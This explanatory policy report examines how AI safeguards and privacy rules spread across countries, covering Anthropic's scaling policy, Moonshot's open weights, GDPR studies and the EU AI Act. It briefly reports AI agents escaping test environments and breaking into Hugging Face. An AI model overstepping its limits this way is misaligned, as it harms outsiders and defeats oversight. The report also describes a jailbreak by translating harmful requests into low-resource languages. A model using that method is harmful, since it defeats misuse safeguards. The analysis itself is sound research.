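Most companies can't see what customers do with a product, but a frontier developer that hosts its own model can check every request as it arrives. That is closer supervision than most head offices have over their own branches. It isn't strictly the corporate route, because the developer's control comes from running the product and not from owning the user. The effect is similar, though, since a decision at headquarters applies even in a country whose law may not require any safety practices.

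### From a policy document to a user abroad

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, has a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). It lists levels of capability that call for stronger protection. One level concerns models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons. For these models, the company commits to maintaining several protections, including *classifier guards*, which are separate programs that screen conversations and block dangerous requests or answers.

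To test its safeguards, Anthropic pays outsiders who discover *jailbreaks*, prompts that get past a safeguard, and in 2026 it also built an automated system to search for them. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes a comparison of this system with the rewards programmes that ran against its biological-weapons classifiers from 20 April to 11 September. Anthropic's goal was for its own methods to match or exceed the combined abilities of all the outside participants, and it recorded the goal as complete in October, ahead of a January 2027 target.

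Someone must also decide whether the protection is good enough for release. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a named member of staff, make this decision. They send their decisions on each periodic risk report to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company.

If a student in a country without an AI law asks Claude how to produce a nerve agent, the same kind of classifier that screens requests from California blocks the request. This happens without anyone in the student's country having to act, and Anthropic may have no office there. If a tester finds a new jailbreak, the company can update the classifier for all users the same week.

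The hypothetical bank's five-step rule arrived intact in about 59% of subsidiaries. A classifier needs only two things to work, the policy and the software, so at the same 90% odds for each it has a 0.9², or 81%, chance of working. Unlike the 59%, this is not a share of locations, because the classifier works either everywhere or nowhere. A developer operating in 100 countries has an 81% chance of protecting all of them and a 19% chance of protecting none.

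For preventing weapons misuse, a shared model is a great improvement over separate branches, because an attacker needs only one gap and there is almost no chance that 100 branches would all carry out a rule correctly. For more scattered harms, such as unfair loan refusals, a shared model has a drawback. When branches differ, a good one can reveal the faults of a bad one, but a flaw in a shared model looks the same in every country, so head office has nothing to compare it with.

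Central safeguards also make the same mistakes everywhere, so a classifier that confuses vaccine research with weapons research will obstruct honest scientists in every country that uses it. Anthropic's policy exempts trusted users from the classifiers, but a small laboratory far from any Anthropic office may find it harder to prove that it qualifies.

The policy also covers only catastrophic risks. Anthropic addresses other problems through its usage policy and its research on social effects. Blocking weapons advice doesn't help when a bank wrongly refuses someone a loan, and the bank's own staff still have to review that decision.

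### What Anthropic held back in 2026

In November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company had delayed *pretraining* its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the reasons. Anthropic wanted better protection for the model's *weights*, the learned numbers needed to run it, and better *alignment*, meaning that the model behaves as its developers intend. No safety incident prompted the decision.

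Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers were not yet good enough for more capable systems. It limited its own employees' use of one model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). The company had already held back its Mythos model for four months, as Constantin (2026) reported in *“I take responsibility”: Amodei defends Anthropic's race to the top*.

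In this case, a company postponed sales in every market because its safeguards fell short of its own standard, so customers in countries with no AI law had to wait as long as those in Europe. Neither case study of ordinary multinationals included a clear example of an AI rule delaying a release.

The account comes from Anthropic, which also decides when its classifiers have improved enough. Anthropic has given staff from METR, SecureBio and Accenture access similar to its employees', so these evaluators may notice if the company reopens releases too early, but they can't make it wait.

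Critics doubt that the restraint goes far. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish news report, says that the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, accuses Anthropic of racing towards AI that can build itself. Citing the *Financial Times*, it also reports that the company had activated part of its safety policy shortly before its stock-market listing. A company about to sell shares has reason to look careful, but also to put its best products on sale.

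One developer's delay in releasing a model protects foreign users only if they can't get a similar model elsewhere. In the passage that StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Somebody in Lima who wants a model that Anthropic is holding back may soon find a similar one at a competitor.

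Lifland (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, argues in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risks from AI very small would take many years of slower development. That is far longer than the American lead over China, so he thinks it probably requires an international agreement. If he's right, a company's headquarters can decide what its own model does in 100 countries and still leave those countries exposed to those risks.

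Amodei's reply, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), is that careful companies change their competitors. He describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices had attracted them, and says those companies then "become much more interested" in the practice. Safety practices could spread this way without common ownership or legal requirements. However, his evidence is his own impression as Anthropic's chief executive, and companies might want to advertise a practice before they want to follow it.

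### When a model leaves its developer

Moonshot AI, a laboratory in Beijing, took another approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro, an *open-weight* model, which means that anybody can download its weights. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the model's training so that the release wouldn't extend what freely available models can do.

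Moonshot tested several models on exploiting real software flaws. A version of K3.1 Pro trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, the released version solved 81%, and their predecessor, K3, solved 33.3%. The cuts removed about a sixth of the improvement over K3, and the released version still solved more than twice as many tasks as K3.

The cuts appear to have achieved Moonshot's modest aim. V4.1-Flash, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, scored 85.7% on the same test. K3.1 Pro would have beaten that score with the cyberattack material included, but scored lower without it. Criminals can still download DeepSeek's higher-scoring model, so the decision slowed the growth of risk from open models more than it reduced the existing risk.

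Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* dates the model's release in the company's apps and paid service to 23 October, and Moonshot had published the weights by 4 November. For up to twelve days, Moonshot, like Anthropic, could add a filter, cut off a suspicious customer or withdraw the model. Once it published the weights, it no longer controlled every copy. According to ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro with better coding skills* (2026), developers could then run and change the system without the company's involvement.

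A filter on Moonshot's servers does not affect people who run a downloaded copy of the model. The choice of training material affects every copy because it shapes the weights themselves, which makes it one of the few safeguards that an open-weight developer can send abroad.

It is not permanent, because anyone with the weights can train the model further. Moonshot built K3.1 Pro by training K3 further, including on cyberattack material, which led to the 90.5% score. A group with similar material and enough computing power could probably restore much of the missing skill. The model's size is some protection. Its nearly three trillion parameters (the individual numbers that make up its weights) would fill about three terabytes at one byte each, far more than an ordinary computer's memory can hold.

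Most people will therefore use the model through a company that has the hardware to host it. Each host can set its own rules, and could in principle add the filter that Moonshot can no longer apply. But a host that downloaded the weights isn't Moonshot's subsidiary and may not be its contractual partner. Moonshot can't recall the weights once they have been downloaded, whereas a parent company can later correct a subsidiary's mistake.

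Open weights can also weaken control inside an ordinary multinational. Suppose the invented bank lets its subsidiaries use only one hosted model, partly because the developer blocks certain uses. If the model refuses a task, a subsidiary's engineers can download an open model and run it on local machines. Head office would then have to rely on audits and local managers again.

### Resellers, customers and languages

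People also sometimes use closed models through other companies, since cloud companies resell access and businesses build products on the models. A bank may limit its chatbot to discussing loans, or choose looser settings where the developer permits them. If a request passes through a reseller's systems, the developer may see less of it and depend on the reseller to look for misuse.

These arrangements depend on contracts, which bring back the bargaining that ownership avoids. Under Anthropic's policy, the Responsible Scaling Officer reviews major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, for consistency with the policy. But a small software firm that builds a medical chatbot for clinics in three countries has a standard agreement with the model's developer, and nobody there will probably look at how the firm uses the model unless a problem is flagged.

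Corporate ownership can also decide who gets access to a model. According to Constantin's report on Amodei's defence of Anthropic, the company turned away firms controlled from the People's Republic of China. If the test is control, a Chinese group's subsidiary in Singapore would be refused, while an independent company there could sign up. The subsidiary might then adopt an open-weight model, with fewer of the safeguards that Anthropic could have applied.

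A safeguard used in every country may still work badly in some languages, because developers have much more English text to train and test with. In 2023 Zheng-Xin Yong, Cristina Menghini and Stephen Bach of Brown University translated harmful requests into languages with little training data, including Zulu and Scots Gaelic. For 79% of the requests, at least one translation got a harmful answer from GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, compared with about 1% in English. OpenAI has long since replaced that model, so the numbers don't describe current products, but they show how wide the gap between languages can be when nobody has tested for it.

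Governments have since begun to test safeguards across languages. In 2025 Singapore's AI safety institute led a joint exercise that put more than 6,000 prompts to two open-weight models in ten languages, including French, Kiswahili and Telugu. The strength of the safeguards varied with both the language and the type of harm. The testers also compared automated scoring with human reviewers and found that the automated scores varied in reliability. This is a problem for developers, who need automated scoring to test dozens of languages cheaply, because the scores may be least reliable where the safeguards are weakest. The exercise covered only two models, and neither was a leading closed system.

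Anthropic compared its automated testing with outside jailbreak hunters to see whether its own findings were more substantial "in aggregate". An aggregate result could hide a weakness in a single language, and the policy's main provisions do not set a separate standard for each language. If attackers can easily translate their requests, everyone's protection depends on the least protected language in which the model is capable enough to be useful.

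Local staff have knowledge that central engineers lack. An employee in Dhaka can tell whether a refusal in Bengali is clear, whether the classifier has missed a euphemism, and whether the phone number in the chatbot's safety advice works in Bangladesh.

### Who can rewrite the rules?

The policy behind the student's blocked request has changed many times. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, notes that the first version committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Version 3.0, from February 2026, separated what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry-wide recommendations on its own.

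Anthropic's reason is that a pause by one careful developer might leave the least careful ones to set the pace. The revised policy still promises that if Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The argument about competitors is reasonable, but it makes the commitment depend on the company's own reading of a race it is taking part in, and a company can nearly always find evidence that a rival is close.

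Anthropic published version 3.4 on 8 July 2026, the fifth version in less than five months. Some of the changes strengthened outside supervision. According to Anthropic's list of updates, version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request external reviews of the company's risk reports and to approve the reviewers. The board must approve any revision in consultation with the trust, and the company must publish the new text by the day it takes effect. Users and governments abroad have no vote, and a change applies to them as soon as it applies at home. Laws that build on such frameworks, as California's does, may limit how far a developer can weaken its framework.

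Anthropic delayed training after its policy had become less strict about pausing, and Amodei presented the delay as voluntary. The company therefore seems to have done more than its written rules required, which is the reverse of ordinary decoupling. Anyone who read only the policy would have underestimated its caution. That is a reason to judge developers by their releases and delays, and to treat the text of a framework as weak evidence in either direction.

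Developers also publish much of the evidence about themselves. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, quotes Amodei's admission that, however long Anthropic's reports are, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Anthropic's policy provides for an outside review about once a year, but the review, much like an ISO/IEC 42001 audit, checks whether the company followed its procedures, not whether the results were safe.

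### Foreign offices and internal use

Unlike Iberdrola's policy, the main provisions of Anthropic's policy do not specify which companies in the group it binds. They refer to "Anthropic", its staff and its models, without mentioning affiliates or foreign offices. This matters for duties that people have to carry out, such as reporting a breach or restricting who can use an unreleased model, but hardly matters for a classifier, which works the same way wherever the staff are.

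Anthropic's policy lets staff report possible breaches anonymously, offers more than one recipient and promises protection from retaliation. An engineer at a foreign subsidiary who sees a colleague bypass a control probably counts as staff. Whether the engineer is actually protected may depend on local employment law and on a local manager who has never met the Responsible Scaling Officer.

The policy is more explicit about internal use. Anthropic's risk reports, which it plans to publish every three to six months, must cover every publicly deployed model. They must cover an internal model only if the company judges that it could pose certain risks significantly greater than those of models in earlier reports. At a minimum, this includes models that the company uses for large-scale research without human involvement. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has chapters on review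 before internal deployment and on monitoring how staff use the models. According to the report, some forms of misalignment are less likely to cause catastrophic harm through customers' use than through the company's own.

Other developers have also extended their frameworks to cover models before release, though at different stages. OpenAI's April 2025 revision required adequate safeguards before deployment for models with "High" capability, and during development as well for those that reached "Critical". In September 2025 Google DeepMind extended its safety reviews from external launches to large-scale internal deployments of models that could greatly speed up AI research. All three companies therefore accept that a model can be dangerous before any customer has it, but each decides for itself when a model has reached the threshold.

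Foreign governments have little chance to intervene while a model is in internal testing, since it has no local users and is not on their market. People abroad can still be harmed, however. In July 2026, OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, which showed that a fault in a developer's own testing can harm outsiders who never agreed to use the model. CyberScoop notes that models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies also escaped their test environments that summer.

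## How does the Brussels effect differ from transmission inside a company?

In the spring of 2018, Google and Facebook changed how they handled personal data to comply with a new EU law, and also applied the changes to their American users. The law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), does not cover dealings between American companies and American customers, and neither company had a European parent to order the change. Many commentators saw the extension to American users as a clear case of the Brussels effect.

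Data protection is a good subject for comparing the Brussels effect with transmission inside a company, because anyone can visit a website from two countries and see whether it behaves differently. Few outsiders can compare a bank's loan procedures this way.

### Bradford's five conditions

The legal scholar Anu Bradford introduced the term "Brussels effect" in a 2012 article. *Measuring the Brussels Effect through Access Requests* (Mahieu, Asghari and colleagues, 2021) sets out the five conditions in her theory. The EU must have a market so large that companies would rather adjust than stop selling there. It needs the regulatory capacity to write workable rules and the legal authority to enforce them. Its rules must be strict, and companies must expect heavy penalties for breaking them. The rules must apply to something that cannot move away, such as customers, rather than something like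 chemical production, which a company can shift to a country with laxer rules. The product must also be hard to split by market, so that making one version for Europe and another for everyone else is expensive.

The EU's market size, regulatory capacity and strict rules, along with customers who stay in the EU, explain why a company obeys those rules there. Only the difficulty of making separate versions of its product gives it a reason to follow them elsewhere. If the European market matters little to a company, it may leave. Some companies, including American news sites, blocked European visitors when the GDPR took effect.

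Bradford distinguishes two forms of the effect. In the *de facto* form, companies apply the EU's standard worldwide although no law outside the EU requires it. In the *de jure* form, other governments pass similar laws. According to Bradford, this happens because companies that have already paid to meet the EU standard lobby for the same rules at home, so that their local competitors have to pay too.

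Governments can also have their own reasons to copy EU law. Since the 1990s, the EU has restricted transfers of personal data to countries that protect it poorly. Canada's lawmakers wanted the EU to recognise Canada's protection as adequate, and this shaped the privacy law they passed in 2000. The EU did so the following year. In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Siegmann and Anderljung add that a government may copy a European rule because it expects the rule to be good, or because the EU promotes it in trade rules and international negotiations.

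### One version or two?

The de facto Brussels effect depends on whether selling one version of a product everywhere costs a company less than maintaining two. Suppose a software firm has changed its product to meet an EU rule and earns 200 million euros a year outside the EU. Selling the EU version everywhere would cost it 1% of that revenue, or 2 million euros a year, because the changed product is a little less profitable. Keeping a separate version for the rest of the world would cost 3 million euros a year in extra engineering, testing and support. The firm would save 1 million euros a year by selling one version, so its customers outside the EU would get the European protections too.

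If the EU version cost the firm 3% of its outside revenue, or 6 million euros, it would keep two versions. The break-even point is 1.5% (3 million divided by 200 million). In general, the firm sells one version if

cost of the EU version (as a share of outside revenue) × outside revenue < yearly cost of a second version.

The firm's size matters too. A company with a billion euros of outside revenue would lose 10 million at 1%, so it would keep two versions unless the second cost more than that. All else being equal, large companies have more reason than small ones to split their products, which fits poorly with a theory whose best-known examples are Google and Facebook.

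Selling the EU version elsewhere can also earn a firm more money. Customers outside the EU may take compliance with EU rules as a sign that a product is trustworthy, and pay more for it. A firm with such customers would sell the EU version everywhere even if a second version cost nothing to make. Frankenreiter, in *Cost-Based California Effects* (2022), argues that researchers should distinguish this motive from the wish to save the cost of a second version. ("California effect" is an older name for the same idea, after that state's car-emission rules.) Both the firm and its customers abroad gain if those customers want the stricter product, but a firm that is only saving the cost of a second version may impose on them a product that neither they nor the firm would have chosen.

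The cost of making a second version of a product depends heavily on how early in development the two versions must diverge. A website can load a different page depending on the visitor's location. If an EU rule affected the data used to train an AI model, the developer might have to train and maintain two models. Siegmann and Anderljung call this "early forking" and expect it to make a single version more attractive.

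### Who decides, and what moves?

The table compares both forms of the Brussels effect with the corporate route.

| | De facto Brussels effect | De jure Brussels effect | Corporate route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The company, on commercial grounds | A foreign government | The parent company |
| What moves | Mostly product features and public terms | A legal duty | Mostly procedures, training and internal tools |
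| Whom it reaches | Customers wherever the company sells the product | All companies the law covers, local ones included | Subsidiaries and the people they deal with |
| How it fails | The company splits the product or leaves the EU | The government does not enforce the law | Staff comply on paper, or the practice fits badly |

The invented bank's loan review shows why it matters whether a rule applies to a product or a procedure. Suppose EU law required a person to review every automated refusal. The bank's European branches would hire reviewers, but that wouldn't make reviewers cheaper for a subsidiary on another continent. The subsidiary can carry on without reviews at no extra cost to the bank, so the market gives the bank no reason to export the rule. The subsidiary will adopt it only if the parent orders it to. Siegmann and Anderljung similarly expected less of a de facto effect for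 credit scoring, because its markets tend to be regional.

The reverse holds for a part of shared software. If the EU required the lending system to record the reasons for each refusal, the bank's engineers would build that feature once, and removing it for other countries might take more work than leaving it in. Foreign customers could then benefit even if the board had never thought about them.

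The routes also differ in who can change the rule. A parent company can make its rule stricter than any law, adapt it for Bangladesh, or drop it next year. A company that follows the EU standard worldwide can't weaken it without losing the European market or paying for a second version. That makes the rule more durable, but a requirement written for Europe may suit people elsewhere badly, and they have no vote on it.

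A law copied from Europe reaches a local company with no foreign owner and no European sales, while the de facto effect and the corporate route do not. The de facto effect may not lead other countries to copy European law, though. In *Catching Spills*, a 2024 NYU Law interview, the law professor Kevin Davis suggests that American companies' use of European privacy terms could make a federal privacy law easier to pass, or could make reform seem less urgent.

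### When an EU rule arrives through the parent

A parent company can also order its foreign units to follow an EU rule. The GDPR gives head offices a strong reason to pay attention, because fines can reach 20 million euros or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A group with a turnover of 5 billion euros could be fined up to 200 million, even if the fault lies in a small European operation.

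The GDPR itself also covers some people outside Europe, which is easy to mistake for the Brussels effect. Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2022) explain in *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance* that the law applies to websites located in the EU, even when their visitors are elsewhere, and to websites located elsewhere that offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour. Only non-European sites dealing with non-European visitors are exempt. A Spanish company that sells directly to a customer in Peru therefore has to follow the GDPR. If it sells through a separate Peruvian subsidiary that handles its own customers' data, the law will usually not apply, and the parent has to decide whether the subsidiary should follow it anyway.

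The best evidence that something inside companies carries EU rules abroad comes from *Filling the Void* (Marotta-Wurgler and Davis, 2024), a study of 177 firms' privacy policies. Firms with a physical presence in the EU were more likely to include GDPR-style protections in their policies for Americans. According to Marotta-Wurgler, this was the strongest predictor of whether a firm extended those protections to Americans. In an interview, she suggests that complying becomes "a bigger deal" for the American arm of a global firm when its European colleagues insist that the law matters.

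The influence seems to run from European offices to American ones, whichever is the parent, and it may work through the advice of lawyers and compliance staff without an order from anyone. This differs somewhat from the route described in earlier sections, where head offices taught subsidiaries, because a European subsidiary can also teach its head office. If so, a multinational with a knowledgeable European office might adopt a European AI practice in its home country before its board has considered the question.

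There are other possible explanations. A firm with an office in Paris probably sells more in Europe than a firm without one, and its lawyers may be less sure which customers the GDPR covers. Either could encourage the firm to adopt a single policy without any influence from European colleagues. Marotta-Wurgler and Davis say only that their finding "suggests" a role for international networks of compliance professionals.

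### What companies promise

Three quarters of the firms that Marotta-Wurgler and Davis studied used the same privacy policy for their American and European websites. Firms were more likely to extend cheap protections to Americans than expensive ones, as we would expect if they use one version to save money. The study did not support the idea that firms extended protections because they feared a regulator would punish them if a European came under the American policy.

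Frankenreiter's results suggest otherwise. He collected the privacy policies of 693 websites every week from late November 2017 to October 2019 to see how American online services responded to the GDPR. Many changed their policies, but only a small minority adopted GDPR-compliant policies worldwide. Most of the companies that updated their policies to comply took steps to limit at least some of the new rights to Europeans.

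Frankenreiter calls this the missing California effect in an article for ProMarket, and describes Google and Facebook as outliers. Facebook announced its worldwide changes during the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained its users' data, so it may have been trying to calm the public more than to save money. Frankenreiter also argues that if ordinary websites can easily treat Europeans and Americans differently, Google and Facebook certainly can. Apart from such prominent firms, the services most likely to extend European-style protection to everyone were dating and "adult entertainment" sites, whose customers have obvious reasons to care about privacy. That fits the idea that some companies earn more by offering the stricter version.

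The two studies conflict less than they appear to, because a company can use one policy for everyone and still promise different rights to different users. Mahieu and colleagues quote the policy of the messaging service WeChat, in which a section on users' rights "applies only to persons that are resident in the European Union". A researcher would find one policy there by counting documents but two by comparing users' rights. A shared policy can also be equally weak for everyone, and Davis says that compliance was imperfect even in the EU.

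### How companies answer requests

Under both the GDPR and Canadian law, people can ask a company for a copy of the data it holds about them. The response shows how the company acts, beyond what its privacy policy says. Mahieu and colleagues had 17 volunteers in Canada and the EU send such requests to airlines and social media companies in April and May 2018, just before the GDPR took effect. Canadian privacy law had not changed in any relevant way, so a change in how companies treated Canadians would need another explanation.

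Of 20 companies that received requests from both a European and a Canadian, 12 gave the same or nearly the same answer. In the other eight cases, the European and the Canadian each got the more helpful reply four times. These differences seem to come from chance or the habits of whichever employee opened the letter. All but one of the 20 companies were from outside the EU, so the GDPR did not oblige them to treat Canadians the same way.

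The companies treated requesters equally, but often poorly. Of the 76 requests in the analysis, sent to 35 companies, only 36% got a helpful answer and about a third got none. Substantive answers typically took about two months, twice the legal limit. United Airlines eventually sent data to a European volunteer who had tried a broken web form, a telephone line and an email address that bounced before writing to the American head office by post. A Canadian who emailed once and gave up received nothing.

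Companies had been even less helpful in 2013, when two studies found that about a fifth of requests succeeded. Mahieu and colleagues used a statistical model to account for differences in sector, company and the volunteers' persistence. They estimated a 91% probability that answers had improved where EU law applied and an 82% probability where it did not. The estimated improvements were also similar in size, with the odds of a helpful answer more than doubling in both groups.

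They attribute the improvement outside the EU's reach to the Brussels effect. But similar gains in both groups could also mean that companies everywhere were getting better at handling data, for example by adding the download tools that many social media services now offer. The comparison with 2013 also rests on little data. The only earlier Canadian data came from 11 requests to social media companies, one of which succeeded, compared with 5 of 21 in 2018.

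The changes in privacy policies are firmer evidence. Nearly all the companies rewrote their policies in April or May 2018, which a gradual trend would not explain, and most showed the same policy to Canadians and Europeans. The share that mentioned a right to complain to a regulator rose from 9 of 33 to 34 of 35.

Mahieu and colleagues think stronger enforcement was the main cause, since the right to see one's data had hardly changed while the possible fines had grown greatly. Before the GDPR, even the highest national maximums were only around 600,000 euros. Their explanation is compatible with Marotta-Wurgler and Davis's finding that fear of sanctions did not explain the American policies. A company may build a procedure for Europeans because it fears a large fine, then offer it to others because the existing procedure costs little to use.

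### What websites do

When someone opens a web page, the page often contacts other companies' servers, such as those of advertising networks. Those companies can then follow the visitor from site to site, often by storing a small file called a cookie. Researchers can record this activity directly, unlike a promise in a policy.

Peukert and colleagues followed 110,706 websites from May 2017 to November 2018 and counted the outside domains each one contacted. They estimated the immediate change when the GDPR took effect on 25 May 2018.

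| Website located in | Audience | Does the GDPR apply? | Fall in outside domains contacted | Fall in domains that set cookies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | EU | Yes | 7.6% | 10.4% |
| EU | Outside the EU | Yes | 4.9% | 6.5% |
| Outside the EU | EU | Yes | 4.5% | 7.0% |
| Outside the EU | Outside the EU | No | 2.2% | 3.1% |

Websites beyond the law's reach also cut their contacts with outside domains, but by less than a third as much as websites fully inside it. This Brussels effect was small and brief. By the end of the study, these sites were contacting more outside domains than before the law. Their use of outside cookies had also returned to its earlier level by October 2018. Cookie use then fell again on all four kinds of site, possibly because Safari and Firefox had begun blocking outside cookies.

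Most of the change came from less popular websites, with little clear change among the thousand most popular. The one-version calculation predicts this, since a small site loses little revenue by following the EU rule everywhere and would find a second version relatively expensive. Small sites may also have been cautious, because those without lawyers may not have known whether the GDPR covered them.

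The study had no group of websites that the GDPR could not have influenced, so Peukert and colleagues are careful about claiming it caused the change. An earlier version, *European Privacy Law and Global Markets for Data* (2020), applied the same method to 25 May 2017, when nothing relevant had happened, and found changes of less than 1%, which gives some reassurance.

The automated browser visited websites from California, so the main results describe what a Californian would have encountered. To check whether location mattered, the 2020 version used other data on 775 websites and found that they had cut outside contacts by 16.7% for visitors in the EU and 16.6% for those in the United States. At that time, the sites seem to have made about the same change for everyone.

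By 2025, the amount of tracking on popular websites depended greatly on the visitor's location. In *Global Web, Local Privacy?*, Yu, Yin and Zimmeck (2026) visited 525 of the world's most popular websites that January from servers in ten countries and compared the 420 sites that loaded properly in all ten. Visitors from Germany and Spain encountered an average of 4.8 tracker connections per site, 50.5% fewer than the 9.7 encountered by visitors from the other eight countries. The United States had the highest average, at 11.7.

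Cookie consent notices followed a similar pattern. Of the 420 sites, 119 (28%) showed a notice in all ten countries, which Yu and colleagues take as evidence of a moderate Brussels effect. Another 107 showed one only in Germany and Spain, or in those two and one other country. Yu and colleagues conclude that EU law mainly acts as a "Brussels shield" that protects people in Europe and does little for anyone else.

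Two other studies support that view. *RegTrack* (2026) looked at 118 sites hosted in the United States and found that 61–64% showed a cookie notice to visitors in France, Germany and Ireland, compared with 27–40% for visitors in North America, India and Singapore. *Cross-Jurisdictional Compliance with Privacy Laws*, by Smeets, Campobasso and Zannone, examined 535 news, shopping and government sites from the EU, Britain, the United States and Canada, and found that sites adapted their privacy options to the visitor's location rather than applying the strictest rule to everyone. Sites that adapted in this way broke EU and British rules more often than the others, so making a special version for Europe doesn't necessarily make a site lawful there.

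The change between 2018 and 2025 may have happened because a second version of a site became cheaper to run. In nearly a quarter of Yu and colleagues' visits, the site contacted a location service run by OneTrust, a company that sells consent notices. If a supplier locates each visitor and chooses the right notice, a second version costs much less than it did when every site had to build its own. In the earlier example, cutting that cost from 3 million euros to 1 million would be enough to make the firm keep two versions. This is only a possible explanation, since the studies covered different sites and measured tracking differently. Equal cuts in tracking in 2018 also do not prove that Europeans and Americans were tracked equally at the time.

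Brazil modelled its data protection law closely on the GDPR, but its regulator has not yet punished websites for ignoring users' consent choices. In the crawl by Yu and colleagues, popular sites showed cookie notices far less often there than in Germany or Spain. South Korea also requires consent in advance, yet 76% of the most popular Korean sites connected to at least one tracker and only 1.8% showed a notice. These laws reach many companies that have no European business, but so far they seem to have changed websites less than the GDPR has in Europe. Yu and colleagues attribute this to weak enforcement, although their data can show only a correlation between enforcement and tracking.

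### Do uniform policies hide different conduct?

The studies find the most uniformity in what companies write and the least in how their websites treat visitors. Mahieu and colleagues suggest that this is because the cost of extending compliance to more users differs between a company's policy, procedures and practice. Once lawyers have written a privacy policy, showing it to everyone costs almost nothing and is cheaper than writing a second one. A procedure such as a download tool is expensive to build but cheap to open to more users. Changing practice by tracking people less reduces advertising revenue in every country where the company does it. The New York Times, for example, stopped using behavioural advertising for its European readers but did not change its practices elsewhere.

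The same company therefore uses one version of the wording, because treating everyone alike costs close to nothing, but keeps two versions of tracking, because a single version may cost several per cent of its revenue.

A small test by Yu and colleagues comes close to showing directly that a cookie notice can look the same in two places but protect people much less in one of them. A count of notices would miss this. The test compared accepting cookies with ignoring the request on 36 popular sites. Ignoring it cut tracker connections by 48.5% in Germany, but by only 21.1% in California on the same sites. The difference may be legal, because Californian law lets companies track people until they object. Some of the sites may also have shown Californians no notice at all.

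The same test shows that the protection in Europe depends partly on what the user does. Yu and colleagues' main results are for a visitor who never clicks on anything, and a German who presses "accept" on every site gives up much of the protection. The crawl also recorded connections but not what the companies did with the data, and it could not detect information passed directly between companies' servers.

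None of these studies followed the same companies through all three levels, so they don't show how many firms with a single policy still behave differently in different places. Some firms may well keep the same promise everywhere. Researchers could test this by visiting the websites of firms whose policies are identical for Americans and Europeans from both places and counting the trackers.

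## Has the EU AI Act changed what companies do outside Europe?

The EU AI Act has changed what some foreign companies write about themselves, and it has given a regulator the power to question the largest model developers. There is little evidence so far that it has changed how companies treat people outside Europe, partly because the rules most likely to do so don't apply yet. Its effects are also harder to study than those of the GDPR, the EU's privacy law, because researchers could compare websites before and after the GDPR took effect on a single day in May 2018. The AI Act takes effect in stages over three and a half years, and the EU has already postponed the stage that matters most to ordinary companies.

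### Whom the Act covers, and from when

The Act places duties on *providers*, which develop AI systems or models and put them on the market, and on *deployers*, which use AI systems in their work. A provider that sells in the EU has to comply wherever it is based. The Act also covers providers and deployers in other countries if the output of their system is used in the EU. In *Artificial intelligence*, the law firm Loyens & Loeff advises multinationals to check whether this applies before they roll out one AI tool across all their companies. The maximum fine for the worst breaches is 35 million euros or 7% of worldwide turnover. For a group with a turnover of 5 billion euros, that is 350 million euros, compared with 200 million under the GDPR.

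In the invented example from Scotland, managers at ScottishPower Renewables want software to rank job applicants. The Act doesn't apply to them if they use the rankings to hire people in Scotland, but it probably does if they rank candidates for a job at the Spanish parent company, because the rankings are then used in Spain.

Even then, the strict rules for hiring software would not bind anyone yet. Press reports differ on the date. Hajdari, in *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules*, a Euronews article, gives August 2026, which was the date in the original Act. An amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI moved it. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) appeared in the official journal on 24 July 2026, nine days before the old deadline. The timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), last updated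 in October 2026, gives these dates:

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on eight practices, such as social scoring |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, and enforcement against model providers |
| 2 December 2026 | A ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent, or images of child abuse |
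| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI built into regulated products |

The EU said it delayed the rules mainly because member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities and the technical standards were not ready. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management for AI providers, in October 2026, and are still writing the others. A company in Japan that wanted to follow the high-risk rules today could read the legal requirements but would find very little guidance on how to meet them.

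The amendment also clarified an exemption for high-risk systems that are lawfully on the EU market before their deadline. Providers can keep selling these systems without meeting the new rules until they significantly change the design. A lender's software supplier therefore has a reason to launch before December 2027 and then change the software as little as possible. The exemption may not last long for software that suppliers update often.

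### What forecasters expected

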